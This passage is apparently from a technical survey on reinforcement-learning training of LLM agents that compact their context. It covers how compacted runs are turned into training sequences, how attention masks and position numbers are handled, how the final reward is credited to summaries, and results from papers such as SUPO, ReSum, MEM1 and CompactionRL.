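The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained in a single window scored 55.0% without folding, but there is no score for it with folding. The nearest substitute is an agent that could compact throughout RL but hadn't first learned to take notes through fine-tuning. It had almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps, so it did nearly all its learning in one window. With folding it scored 57.5%, compared with 66.3% for an agent trained with both fine-tuning and RL. The 8.8-point gap reflects a lack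 of practice in note-taking as much as unfamiliar contexts. The agent's behavior in training also shows that an agent can learn to avoid compaction even when it is switched on, and will then see hardly any compacted contexts.

In the same experiments, one very large apparent drop in performance came from answer formatting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 56.7% of questions correctly with the full book in its context and only 13.1% in the note-taking harness. It never wrote a note, so compaction left it with nothing from its earlier work, but it also gave its answer in the required format in only 21.4% of attempts. After the researchers corrected for format, it scored 57.1%, about the same as with the full book.

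Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReSum* that web-search agents reason less well from summaries if they never saw any in training. Without further training, their agents improved by 4.5% on average when a separate model summarized their histories. RL with summaries added another 8.2%. That second gain fits the argument, but it also includes whatever improvement the agents would have gotten from more RL of any kind. Wu and colleagues also trained comparison agents with ordinary RL but tested each agent only in the setting it had trained in, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

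### Losses that matched training does not remove

Compaction can hurt an agent because it discards information. In *Continuous Context Management*, Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme form in which the agent rewrites a short memory at every turn and then sees only the task, that memory and the newest observation. They ran four models as released on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The number of solved tasks fell from 52 to 36 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 38 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 31 to 26 for GLM-5, but rose from 56 to 57 for Kimi K3. The longest prompt with full history had about 131,000 tokens, so these agents had little need for the extra room that compaction creates, and its harm is easier to see than in the GLM tests. But the memories never exceeded 1,403 tokens, so the losses reflect both unfamiliar contexts and missing facts, in unknown proportions.

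Hoy and colleagues also trained separate agents to work with full histories and with per-turn memory. On Endless Terminals, another set of command-line tasks, Qwen3-8B started at about 20% in both settings. RL with the final reward alone raised its score to 35.33% with full histories and 29.00% with memory. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained agents scored 82.81% and 32.81%, respectively. Each agent worked in the kind of context it had trained on, so a context mismatch can't explain these gaps. Two possible causes are the loss of discarded information and the difficulty of learning to maintain a useful memory from a single reward at the end. The researchers report each agent's best checkpoint on the test tasks, which inflates all of these scores.

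*Agent-R1* (2025) includes a small comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same RL method, a small model did best with a sliding window, less well with its whole history and worst with summaries. This result also depends on the quality of the shortened history, and the summaries may have been poor.

Compaction can also fail completely without stopping the training run. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign for terminal agents in which the context budget didn't fit the requested summary length. As a result, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, and their runs grew from an average of 22 turns to 30, but the system kept producing rollouts and rewards. Even if the trainer had reproduced these contexts exactly, leaving no mismatch, the agents would still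 have been learning to cope with an avoidable fault.

### Extra tokens and small samples

When compaction is compared with a plain window of the same size, the agent with compaction can usually do more work. In the search experiments in *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents that managed their context could use up to 192,000 tokens in total within a 32,000-token window. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, ordinary RL reached 28.9%, a method with rolling summaries reached 36.1%, and ECHO, which keeps a short record of each turn and selects from these records, reached 43.4%. The summaries led to more turns and longer responses, so some of their lead over ordinary RL may come from extra work. Extra work doesn't explain ECHO's lead over the summary method, because ECHO used fewer turns and less text. But ECHO also assigns credit differently in training, so this comparison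 doesn't measure the effect of matching training contexts to those seen in use either.

In the GLM experiments, this confound is weakest when both agents are used with compaction on, because their budgets are then equal and only their training differs. The estimate of four to eight points comes from these comparisons, where the scores were 66.4 against 62.5 for GLM-4.5-Air and 56.0 against 48.2 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

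These numbers are uncertain because the samples are small. For Li and colleagues' agent trained with compaction, the standard deviation between evaluation runs on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points, depending on the settings. If it is 2 points for both agents in a comparison, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 7.8-point gap for GLM-4.7-Flash is far larger than that, and the 3.9-point gap for GLM-4.5-Air is probably more than run-to-run noise.

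Repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. At a success rate of 60%, a score on 200 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Testing both agents on the same tasks cancels some of this error, but we can't tell how much from the published averages. Training could also produce a different result if repeated. Li and colleagues repeated the training with compaction using two random seeds and report similar performance, but they give no scores and mention no repeat of the training without compaction. Each Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.1 points, so GLM-4.5-Air's 2.6-point advantage there amounts to between two and three tasks and could easily be chance.

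## How is a compacted run turned into training examples?

To train an agent on the contexts it worked from, the trainer has to recover them from the recorded rollout. It can't join all the steps into one sequence, because a compacted context doesn't extend the one before it. *Sequence Extension*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' training service, uses the term "extension property" for the condition that compaction breaks.

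### A run with two compactions

Take the invoice importer again, and suppose the agent finishes at turn 100, after compactions at turns 42 and 81. The model then worked in three contexts, each of which grew until the harness replaced it or the task ended:

- **Turns 1–42:** the instructions (system prompt, tool definitions and task), then turns 1 to 42, then the writing of summary 1.
- **Turns 43–81:** the same instructions, then summary 1 and copies of turns 41 and 42, then turns 43 to 81, then the writing of summary 2.
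- **Turns 82–100:** the same instructions, then summary 2 and copies of turns 80 and 81, then turns 82 to 100.

The three contexts begin with the same instructions and then diverge, so together they form a tree with one branch per context. A run with K compactions has K + 1 branches.

Real trees are more complicated, as in a *QwenGyre* run where a main agent and a sub-agent both compacted. Their histories forked after 168 and 193 messages, where one path continued the task and another contained a request for a summary. The tree had ten complete paths, each 53 to 293 messages long.

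Other harness features create branches. *Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists parallel tool calls, sub-agents, text that comes back as different tokens, and reasoning that the harness strips between turns.

### Two shortcuts and their errors

One shortcut is to train on only the final context. The model then learns nothing from turns 1 to 79 or from the writing of either summary. If the trainer treats the copies of turns 80 and 81 as ordinary outputs, it also trains the model to produce them from a summary that the agent wrote only after those turns. *MemoryWalker* calls this "time-travel leakage".

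Suppose the agent chose to rerun the tests at turn 81 with probability 0.40. Summary 2 mentions the rerun, so if the trainer computes the action's probability with that summary in the context, it might get 0.95. The ratio of the new probability to the old one is then about 2.4, so clipping removes the update for a good action. If the trainer recomputes the old probability in the same wrong context, the ratio is 1, but the update is still small. In the one-logit model used earlier, it raises the logit by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 instead of 0.60. This small update teaches the model to repeat what a summary says it did.

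A related shortcut keeps only the longest path. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, both ways. It scored 20.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on the longest path and 28.8 when trained on the whole tree. They ran this test with the harness feature that strips reasoning, so the result is evidence about the effect of discarding outputs, not about summaries in particular.

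The other common shortcut joins everything in the order it happened. The agent's later actions then follow text it could no longer see when it took them, which causes the wrong updates derived earlier. For this run, the joined sequence is also 126,700 tokens long, about twice the agent's 64,000-token budget, so the trainer trains the agent on its last actions at a context length it never works with.

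### One training sequence per branch

The direct fix is to make each branch its own training sequence. Turn 43 then follows the instructions, summary 1 and turns 41 and 42, exactly as it did in the run. *MemAgent*, a method for reading long documents piece by piece while overwriting a short memory, similarly treats the pieces as independent conversations.

The trainer has to count each output only once. Turns 41 and 42 are training targets in the branch where the agent generated them, but in the next branch they are only input, as is the reinserted summary. Outputs could also be counted twice when a task action and a summary request branch from the same history, because every earlier action then appears in both branches. *QwenGyre* keeps the shared history as context in both branches but counts the outputs in that history toward the loss in only one.

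Averaging the loss over paths instead gives the shared outputs more weight. If there are P paths, and token t has loss ℓₜ and lies on gₜ of them, then

(1/P) Σ_paths Σₜ ℓₜ = Σₜ (gₜ/P) ℓₜ

With two paths, every output in the shared history has weight 1, while the task action and the summary after the fork each have weight ½. Wang and colleagues point out that giving every token the same weight is an equally valid but different objective. Both weightings use the right contexts, so the choice only affects how much summaries count relative to the work before them.

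The sequences also have to reuse the original tokens, for the reason the "Skinny" example showed. According to Hugging Face's guide *Agentic RL*, the code doesn't crash when the tokens differ.

*MemoryWalker*'s LogitTree is an exact method in this family. It processes the tree segment by segment and needs K + 1 backward passes (which compute the gradient from the loss), so the invoice run needs three. If each pass covers one branch, as the count suggests, the number of passes overstates the extra work, because three short passes can process about as many tokens as one long one.

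### Packing the tree into one pass

The trainer can also lay all the branches end to end and process them in a single pass. This needs an attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens each token can use. Wang and colleagues allow token i to attend to token j only if j comes no later than i and both lie on a common path from the trunk to the end of a branch. Turn 43 can attend to the instructions, the copy of summary 1 and the copies of turns 41 and 42, but not to turns 1 to 40.

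The model also uses each token's position number, so the mask isn't enough by itself. In the packed sequence, turn 43 starts at token 59,501, after the whole first branch. When the agent ran, it started at token 7,501. Wang and colleagues therefore number each token by its position along its own path. With the mask and these position numbers, the packed tree gives the same probabilities and gradients as separate sequences, apart from rounding. In high-precision tests on a small model, the gradients differed by less than one part in 10,000.

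*MemoryWalker*'s version is a packed "4D" mask, whose dimensions are the sequence in the batch, the attention head, the token that attends and the token it attends to. Training with it takes one backward pass, but requires a custom kernel (low-level code for the graphics processor) and a record of what the harness removed. A full mask for the invoice run would have about 18 billion entries, or 18 gigabytes at one byte each. Wang and colleagues' kernel instead stores only the start and end of each permitted stretch and skips the hidden blocks.

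A mask isn't enough for some newer models, which replace part of their attention layers with layers that pass a running state from each token to the next. The state at the end of one branch would flow into the next branch even if the mask hid every token. Wang and colleagues instead start each branch from the state at the point where it forked. But these layers process tokens in fixed-size chunks, and ordinary software doesn't expose the state in the middle of a chunk. *HARTS* (2026), a training system for such models, recovers that state by replaying less than one chunk of text.

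A large tree may not fit in memory. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the tree has 83,000 distinct tokens, but the processor can hold only 60,000. Processing the tree as separate sequences would take 164,000 tokens. Simply splitting it would take 102,000, because each part repeats the text before the cut. Their method stores the results at the cut and later passes the gradients back through it, so it processes only the original 83,000.

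### MEM1's approximate mask

An earlier method, *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), trained a search agent to write a new "internal state" at every turn, combining memory with reasoning. Once the agent has written a new state, the harness drops the previous state, query and search result. For training, the researchers join all the turns into one sequence, keeping only one copy of each piece of text, and mask it so that each token attends only to what was in memory when the model wrote it.

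Zhou and colleagues write in their main text that the probability ratio remains valid under this mask, but they acknowledge in the appendix that the position numbers don't match those in use. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, and the old state, query and result together have 600. The new state starts at position 801 when the agent writes it. By the next turn, the harness has removed the 600 tokens, so the same state starts at position 201. The training sequence contains only one copy of the state, numbered from 801. Matching both positions would require duplicating every state, which Zhou and colleagues rejected because the longer sequences would slow training. They compare the shift to extra white space in the text and say that it has no significant effect on their results.

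The single copy causes another problem, which the appendix doesn't discuss. A token's internal representation depends on everything the token attended to. The agent attended to the search result while writing its new state, so the state's representation can carry information from the result that isn't in the words. In training, the next turn attends to this same representation. In use, the harness sends the state as text without the old result, and the model computes a new representation from the words alone. The mask stops the next turn from attending to the discarded result directly, but information from the result can still reach it through the state. A duplicate of the state that can't attend to the result would prevent this, which is why the packed tree includes a fresh copy of every reinserted summary.

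Both errors may be harmless at MEM1's scale, where contexts peak at roughly 600 to 1,000 tokens. After training on pairs of questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent correctly answered an average of 1.97 questions in sets of 16, compared with 0.57 for an untrained model twice its size. So an approximate mask can still produce a useful agent, although this comparison doesn't measure how well an exact mask would have done. In the invoice run, however, the position of summary 1 would be off by 50,400 tokens, and the indirect route could carry information from 40 discarded turns.

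### What exact training costs

The table shows how many tokens the trainer has to process for the invoice run. Each turn has 1,200 tokens, of which the model writes 300, and each summary has 1,600. The counts exclude the short requests for summaries.

| Training method | Tokens | Same contexts as in use? |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence per model call | 2,851,000 | Yes |
| One sequence per branch | 141,700 | Yes |
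| Packed tree with mask and corrected positions | 134,700 | Yes |
| All text joined once, with a MEM1-style mask | 126,700 | Approximately |
| All text joined once, no special mask | 126,700 | No |
| Final context only | 30,300 | Only for turns 82–100 |

Exact training, with one sequence per branch, takes only 12% more tokens here than joining everything into one sequence. It can even take less computation, because attention compares pairs of tokens. The three branches have 3.6 billion pairs in total, while the joined sequence has about 8.0 billion without a special mask.

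Making a separate sequence for every model call takes a lot of compute, because each sequence repeats most of the history. It makes sense for a sliding window, whose contexts change at every turn, and the "history-aware" training described earlier works this way. Shao and colleagues reduce the compute in *FoldAct* by training on only some of the turns. When the agent summarizes only occasionally, most calls still extend the previous one, so the trainer can merge them.

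This also explains the large speed-ups some papers report from sharing repeated text. *psRL* (2026), another training system, reports that when the trainer cut rollouts into one cumulative sequence per step, 94.5% of the text was repeated in a simulated household and 90.2% in an online shop. On coding rollouts whose harness stripped old reasoning, Wang and colleagues' method ran about six times as fast as processing each sequence separately, and the amount of repetition limited the possible speed-up to 6.5 times. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, gives a speed-up of up to 40 times.

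For the invoice run, the packed tree uses one twenty-first as many tokens as one sequence per call, but only 5% fewer than one sequence per branch, because the branches share only the 3,500 tokens of instructions. In *QwenGyre*'s run, the tree contains 1,347 messages and separate paths would contain 1,716. That is 22% fewer messages, though the saving in tokens depends on how long the repeated messages are. A developer whose agent compacts only a few times per task can therefore get exact training from separate branches, without a custom kernel.

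### SDCC, the cheaper approximation

*MemoryWalker* also proposes an approximate method, Self-Distillation for Conditioning Consistency, or SDCC. Distillation trains a "student" model to match the output probabilities of a "teacher", and here the same model plays both roles. At each compaction, the teacher gets a reconstruction of the context from before the compaction, and the student gets the compacted one. SDCC then reduces

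KL( π(· | context before compaction) ‖ π(· | compacted context) )

while a "stop-gradient" holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. In the earlier example of rerunning the tests, this divergence is 0.37, and the update would move the probability after compaction from 0.5 toward 0.9.

SDCC addresses the mismatch by making the model behave similarly in both contexts, so it matters less which one the trainer uses. It needs only one backward pass, but the teacher's probabilities still require a forward pass through the longer context, so the saving in total computation may be modest for a run with few compactions.

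Jiang and colleagues use a related teacher and student setup after each compaction, with a stop-gradient on the sampling of the text that follows. They split the exact gradient into the change in the divergence at each token and the policy's effect on which texts it later produces. The stop-gradient removes the second part, so each token is trained only on the difference between teacher and student at that token, even if it leads to later text where the two disagree more.

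*MemoryWalker* gives a bound on what remains after SDCC. If the divergence at each compaction is still ε, the total-variation gap between training and use is O(√ε), meaning at most some constant times the square root of ε. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, supplies a constant for a single compaction:

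gap ≤ √(ε/2)

In the example above, where ε = 0.37, the bound is 0.43 and the true gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If SDCC brings ε down to 0.02, the bound falls to 0.10. The probability that the agent reruns the tests after compaction would then be at least 0.80, and its actual value would be about 0.83. Because of the square root, halving the gap requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

The errors also add up. If each of ten compactions contributes a divergence of 0.02, the total is 0.2 and the bound on the whole run is √0.1, or about 0.32. ε also has to cover everything the agent writes after a compaction, not just one token. A divergence of 0.02 per token over a 300-token action adds up to 6, which gives a bound of 1.7. That bound is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. Training can't always push ε to zero, because when two histories call for different actions but compact to the same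 context, the student has to use the same probabilities for both.

A perfect match in probabilities would remove the drift described earlier, but it wouldn't make the update exact. Two contexts can give an action the same probability and still have different gradients, so a trainer that uses the wrong context can still change the weights in the wrong direction.

*MemoryWalker* tested the methods on seven web-search benchmarks with five harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source coding harness OpenCode, and AgentFold, a web agent that manages its own context (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). With the exact methods, the gap between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probabilities was no larger than in runs without compression. SDCC closed much of the gap that ordinary training leaves, and rewards during training were higher.

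The abstract ranks the methods but gives no figures for how much of the gap remained or how much the rewards rose. Reducing the gap is part of what SDCC directly optimizes, so the higher rewards are more informative than the smaller gap. But those rewards come from training rollouts, and an agent could score well there without doing better on new tasks.

### When the harness doesn't reveal what it removed

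Building the packed mask requires knowing which text each compaction removed. A developer can find this out from the code of an open-source harness, which is why *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its main example. A closed harness may not provide this information, and *MemoryWalker* presents SDCC as the method that still works in that case.

In many cases, however, a developer can train on exactly what the model saw without the harness's cooperation. If the harness calls a model that the developer runs, every working context passes through the developer's server, which can save the tokens of each request and reply. The trainer then compares each new request with the earlier ones. If the request begins with an earlier request and its reply, the trainer extends that sequence. Otherwise, it starts a new branch. This method works regardless of why the text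 changed. Wang and colleagues built their trees from Claude Code rollouts. MiniMax's *Forge*, an account of the company's training system, reports that built-in context management produces requests with long identical openings.

This comparison sometimes starts an unnecessary branch, for example when the same word is later split into different tokens. The extra branch uses more computation, but the contexts are still correct. The same log also contains most of the information required for SDCC's teacher, because the last request and reply before a compaction include the text that the harness was about to shorten.

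A compacted run can't be recovered exactly from an incomplete log. A transcript that someone else collected may contain only the final context, or only text without the original tokens. OpenAI's encrypted compaction items are a harder case, because a customer can store them and send them back but can't read the state inside. Anyone training another model on such a run would have to guess what information the agent had after the compaction.

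## How does the final reward reach summaries and actions across a compaction?

Even with the right context for every output, the trainer has to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage each one. In the invoice run, the only reward for all 100 turns and both summaries is one test result after turn 100. Cursor, the company behind the coding agent Composer, notes that rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes the final reward a noisy guide to where a run went wrong. Compaction adds to the noise because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries.

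Suppose half of the agent's first summaries mention the payroll comment, and 60% of those runs succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each run gets an advantage of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Summaries that mention the comment have an average advantage of +0.2. The trainer would need about a hundred such summaries for that average to be two standard errors above zero.

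### Summaries as actions

A method called SUPO, short for "summarization augmented policy optimization", treats each summary as an action of the policy. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, introduced it, and the ACL conference published the work in 2026 as *Beyond the Context Window*. Let v be a fixed instruction to write a summary and L a length threshold. The next working context follows one of three rules:

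- cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ) while the result is shorter than L
- cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ, v) once it reaches L
- cₜ₊₁ = (c₁, aₜ) if cₜ already contains v

In the third case, aₜ is the summary itself, and the agent continues from the initial prompt c₁ and the summary alone. A run therefore splits into sub-trajectories, the branches of the previous section. Each consists of some turns followed by a summary, except the last, which ends with the final answer. Write Sᵢ for the output that ends branch i. The policy gradient is

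∇J = E[ R Σᵢ ( Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | c₁, Sᵢ₋₁, earlier turns of branch i) + ∇ log π_θ(Sᵢ | c₁, Sᵢ₋₁, all turns of branch i, v) ) ]

The first branch has no Sᵢ₋₁, and the last has no v. This is the correct gradient from earlier in a more explicit form, with the reward R as the advantage. (The theorem as printed puts the summary term inside the sum over turns, which would count each summary once per turn. The proof counts it once.)

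The formula contains no derivative of the later actions with respect to the summary, because the summary affects those actions only through the text they are conditioned on. The trainer samples a summary, then makes it more or less likely depending on how the run ends. Over many runs, summaries that lead to success become more common.

Lu and colleagues depart from these rules in one respect. If the latest tool result takes the context over the threshold, the harness discards that result and the action that produced it before requesting the summary. This stops one long document from overflowing the window, but the discarded action then appears in neither the training sequences nor the summary. A search agent can repeat the search, but a coding agent might have edited a file and would continue with no record of the edit.

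### One advantage for the whole run

SUPO builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the group method described in the first section, and uses eight rollouts per task. Every turn and summary in a rollout shares one advantage. Cursor similarly applies the final reward to all tokens Composer produces, including its summaries.

The trainer has to average the group's rewards over rollouts, not branches. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed after three branches each, and the other six fail in a single branch. Averaging over rollouts gives tokens in successful rollouts an advantage of +1.73 and tokens in failed ones −0.58. If the trainer instead counts each branch separately, there are six successes and six failures, and the advantages become +1 and −1. The long successful rollouts then get less reinforcement, which Lu and colleagues suspect is why this variant performed worse in their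 tests.

SUPO also leaves out of the update any run that reaches its maximum number of steps or summaries without giving a final answer. Otherwise, a run with good summaries that ran out of steps would count as a failure, and training would discourage those summaries. According to the published formulas, the zero rewards of these runs still enter the group average. If four of the six failures in the example are overlong, the successes keep their +1.73 and the other two failures their −0.58, but the four overlong runs have no effect. The positive updates in the group then outweigh the negative ones, so on the whole they reinforce what the agent did.

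Lu and colleagues tested SUPO on CodeGym, a set of synthetic problems that the agent solves through many small function calls, and on BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved after training.

| Training | CodeGym | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without summaries | 44.5 | 39.0 |
| SUPO | 47.7 | 53.0 |
| SUPO, advantage averaged over branches | 42.1 | 49.0 |
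| SUPO, overlong runs included | 45.3 | 44.0 |

On CodeGym, SUPO used up to eight contexts of 4,000 tokens and GRPO had one of 32,000, so their total budgets were equal. SUPO scored 3.2 points higher, a difference of only four of the 128 test tasks. The result is stronger evidence that an agent can learn to work in a much smaller window than it is that the agent solves more problems.

The 14-point lead on BrowseComp-Plus is harder to attribute to chance, even with only 100 test questions. But SUPO could fill three 64,000-token windows while GRPO could fill only one, and after training SUPO's agent averaged 19.2 tool calls, compared with 6.7 for GRPO's. The extra windows added three points before training (31% against 28%), so most of the lead appeared during training. Some of it may still come from practice on longer searches rather than better summaries.

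Including overlong runs made the agents stop summarizing. More and more runs finished in a single context, and the success rate of runs with a summary fell to zero. The BrowseComp-Plus score for this variant isn't quite comparable, because Lu and colleagues ended its training after three passes through the data instead of five.

They also give examples of summaries from before and after training. One CodeGym task requires comparing every pair of students in a list by height. The untrained model's summary recorded a count of 28 and advised comparing the remaining pairs, but didn't identify them. The trained model recorded a count of 41 and the next pair to compare, (5, 7). It gave the last pair compared as (4, 6), apparently a mistake for (5, 6), but the count and the next pair are consistent and are enough to continue. The model received no separate reward for recording its position, so the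 final reward alone can teach it what to include.

SUPO trained its search agent with at most two summaries per run. Raising that limit in testing increased accuracy from 53% to as much as 60%.

### Training the agent but not the summarizer

In ReSum, a separate model writes the summaries, and RL doesn't update that model. Wu and colleagues first trained this summarizer to imitate more than 9,000 summaries from a larger model. They then trained the search agent with GRPO, treating each stretch of work between summaries as a separate episode. All the episodes in a run share the advantage computed from the final answer.

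When the summarizer is fixed, its summary is part of the agent's input, much like a tool result. Training can still teach the agent to reason from summaries, and to gather information in a way that leads to good ones, since the summarizer reads the agent's work from before the compaction. A fixed summarizer also removes one source of drift in the contexts. But the final reward can't correct the summarizer if it leaves out a necessary detail. The choice of summarizer also matters a lot. With the smallest agent as released, accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, ranged from 27.5% to 40.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries.

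Wu and colleagues describe testing each trained agent in the setting it was trained in, but their March 2026 results also include agents trained with ordinary GRPO and then given summaries in use. Averaged over three agents and three benchmarks, scores with summaries were 23.3% before RL, 25.4% after ordinary GRPO and 27.7% after GRPO with summaries. Training with summaries added about 4.4 points (less than the 8.2% in the abstract), and ordinary training added about 2. The 2.4-point difference is a fairer estimate of the benefit of matched training, although longer training runs could account for part of it.

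### Penalties for poor context management

Agents trained on the final reward alone don't always learn to manage their context well. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent can open a branch for a subtask and then return to the main thread with a short message. The harness removes the branch's intermediate steps and keeps the message. With only the final reward, the agents did too much work in the main thread, or kept working in a branch after finishing its subtask.

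The researchers' method, FoldGRPO, adds a penalty Q to the reward of individual tokens:

- −1 for main-thread tokens once the main thread fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for every token in a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano
- −1 for every token in a turn whose tool call fails

The advantage of token t in rollout j is then

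Âⱼₜ = (clip(Rⱼ + Qⱼₜ, 0, 1) − average reward) / standard deviation

Because the clip sets the lower limit at zero, the penalties matter only in successful runs. If two of eight runs succeed, an ordinary token in a successful run gets +1.73, a token in a stray branch gets +1.27, and a token in an overfull main thread gets −0.58. Every token in a failed run also gets −0.58, however well the agent managed its context, because R is already zero.

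The penalties changed behavior far more than accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, 61.2% of runs finished within the context limit after ordinary GRPO and 96.2% after FoldGRPO, and the main thread shrank from about 48,900 tokens to 8,900. The agent solved only slightly more tasks, 58.0% compared with 56.4%. On BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 62.0% of questions correctly after FoldGRPO and 56.7% after GRPO, a difference of eight questions out of 150. Sun and colleagues give no separate reward for including the right facts in a return message, so training still relies on the final reward to make these messages useful to later work.

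*Self-Credit* (2026) assigns more detailed credit by starting with one advantage for the whole run, then reweighting it using the turns that the agent cites as decisive in its summaries. This needs no hand-written rules about context use, but an agent that misjudges which step mattered would misdirect its own training.

### A critic instead of a group

CompactionRL uses a critic and one rollout per prompt at a time, so no rollout has to wait for the slowest in a group. Li and colleagues note that compaction would lengthen that wait by making run lengths vary more. Unlike a group average, the critic's prediction of the final reward can change within a run, for example when a summary gives the agent a poor basis for continuing.

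To get an advantage from these predictions, Li and colleagues use a standard method called generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. Let V(cₜ) be the critic's prediction just before token t, and rₜ the reward at that token. The method first computes a residual:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(cₜ₊₁) − V(cₜ)

The reward is zero until the end, and Li and colleagues set the discount γ to 1. Until then, δ is simply the change in the prediction. If the agent deletes a file it needs and the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.3, δ is −0.3. The advantage adds up the present and later residuals, with weights that decline:

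Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ near zero, the advantage relies on the immediate change in the critic's prediction. With γ = λ = 1, the sum reduces to R − V(cₜ), the difference between the outcome and that prediction at cₜ.

Each execution stretch and each summary is a separate segment here, and the trainer computes the sum within one segment at a time. It puts the final reward at the end of every segment, as though the task had ended there. A summary then appears to come right before the outcome, even if the agent worked for another 20,000 tokens. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the local estimate:

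Â = (γλ)ᴺ A_local

N is the number of trained tokens in later segments. Tool results don't count toward it, because the model didn't write them.

A run might generate 30,000 tokens before a compaction, an 800-token summary, and 20,000 tokens afterward. Li and colleagues set λ = 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is a response length, so l = 20,000 gives λ = 1 − 1/30,000. The table shows the correction and the effect of averaging the loss by segment.

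| Segment | Generated tokens | Later tokens N | Factor (γλ)ᴺ | Relative token weight, loss averaged by segment | Relative token weight, loss averaged by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 30,000 | 20,800 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Summary | 800 | 20,000 | 0.51 | 37.5 | 1 |
| After compaction | 20,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1 |

Without the correction, the final reward has a weight of 0.97 in the estimate for the summary's first token but only 0.51 in the estimate for the first token after the compaction, so the summary would look closer to the outcome than the work that followed it. With the correction, the weights are 0.50 and 0.51.

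The last two columns concern how the loss is averaged. If each segment has equal weight, every token in the first segment has a weight of 1/3 ÷ 30,000, and every summary token has a weight of 1/3 ÷ 800, which is 37.5 times as large. A rollout with more compactions would also count for more, because it has more segments. Li and colleagues therefore weight every generated token equally, which makes the summary 1.6% of the total in this example. Lu and colleagues do the same in SUPO, which matches the gradient above, where each action counts once. Wu and colleagues average by segment, but they don't train on summaries, so they avoid the most extreme imbalance.

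### What the correction leaves out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is an approximation. An exact calculation would pass residuals back from each segment to the one before it, so the trainer could no longer process the segments in parallel.

The factor gives the final reward the weight it would have in one continuous sequence, but it also shrinks everything else in the estimate. In the file example, the critic's prediction drops by 0.3 immediately after the deletion, and an exact calculation would include the full −0.3. If the deletion happens in the first segment of the run above, the corrected estimate includes only about −0.15.

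The local estimate also doesn't compare the critic's predictions before and after the compaction. In an exact calculation, a vague summary that lowers the prediction from 0.6 to 0.4 would produce a residual of −0.2 where the new context begins. CompactionRL uses the final reward instead of making this comparison, so the summary's estimate includes the effects of chance in everything that happens later. But even the exact calculation might fail to detect that the payroll comment was lost, because the critic reads the same shortened context as the agent.

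If the critic's predictions were perfect, uncorrected estimates would not give too much credit to early segments. Later changes in a correct prediction average out to zero, so the local estimate would already equal the true advantage on average, and the correction would just halve the updates for the first segment. A smaller weight may still help, because the uncorrected estimates for early segments depend heavily on an outcome far in the future, which makes them noisy. Real critics also make errors, so only an experiment can show whether the correction helps.

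### What each part contributed

Li and colleagues tested the method on GLM-4.5-Air, removing one part at a time. They measured all of these scores with compaction switched on in use.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| Without training on summary tokens | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Without the cross-segment correction | 63.0 | 22.5 |
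| Without the token-level loss | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| SUPO, in Li and colleagues' implementation | 61.8 | 21.3 |

The token-level loss matters most. Without it, RL produced almost no improvement, which fits the large imbalance in the worked example. Removing the correction lowered the score by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on Terminal-Bench, so the correction seems to help despite being approximate. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these variants, and the Terminal-Bench difference is only about three tasks.

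How much training on the summary tokens helps depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the variant that masks these tokens kept about 70% of the improvement from RL, both for GLM-4.5-Air and for the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash. Most of the gain there seems to come from practice at working with compacted contexts. On Terminal-Bench, masking removed nearly all of the larger model's gain and lowered the smaller model's score by 7.8 points. Training on actions alone can still change how the model summarizes, because the same weights produce both the summaries and the actions.

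Li and colleagues chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details the agent will need. Others give summaries their own training signal. Shao and colleagues compute separate losses for summaries and actions, and Jiang and colleagues evaluate the effect of each compaction directly.

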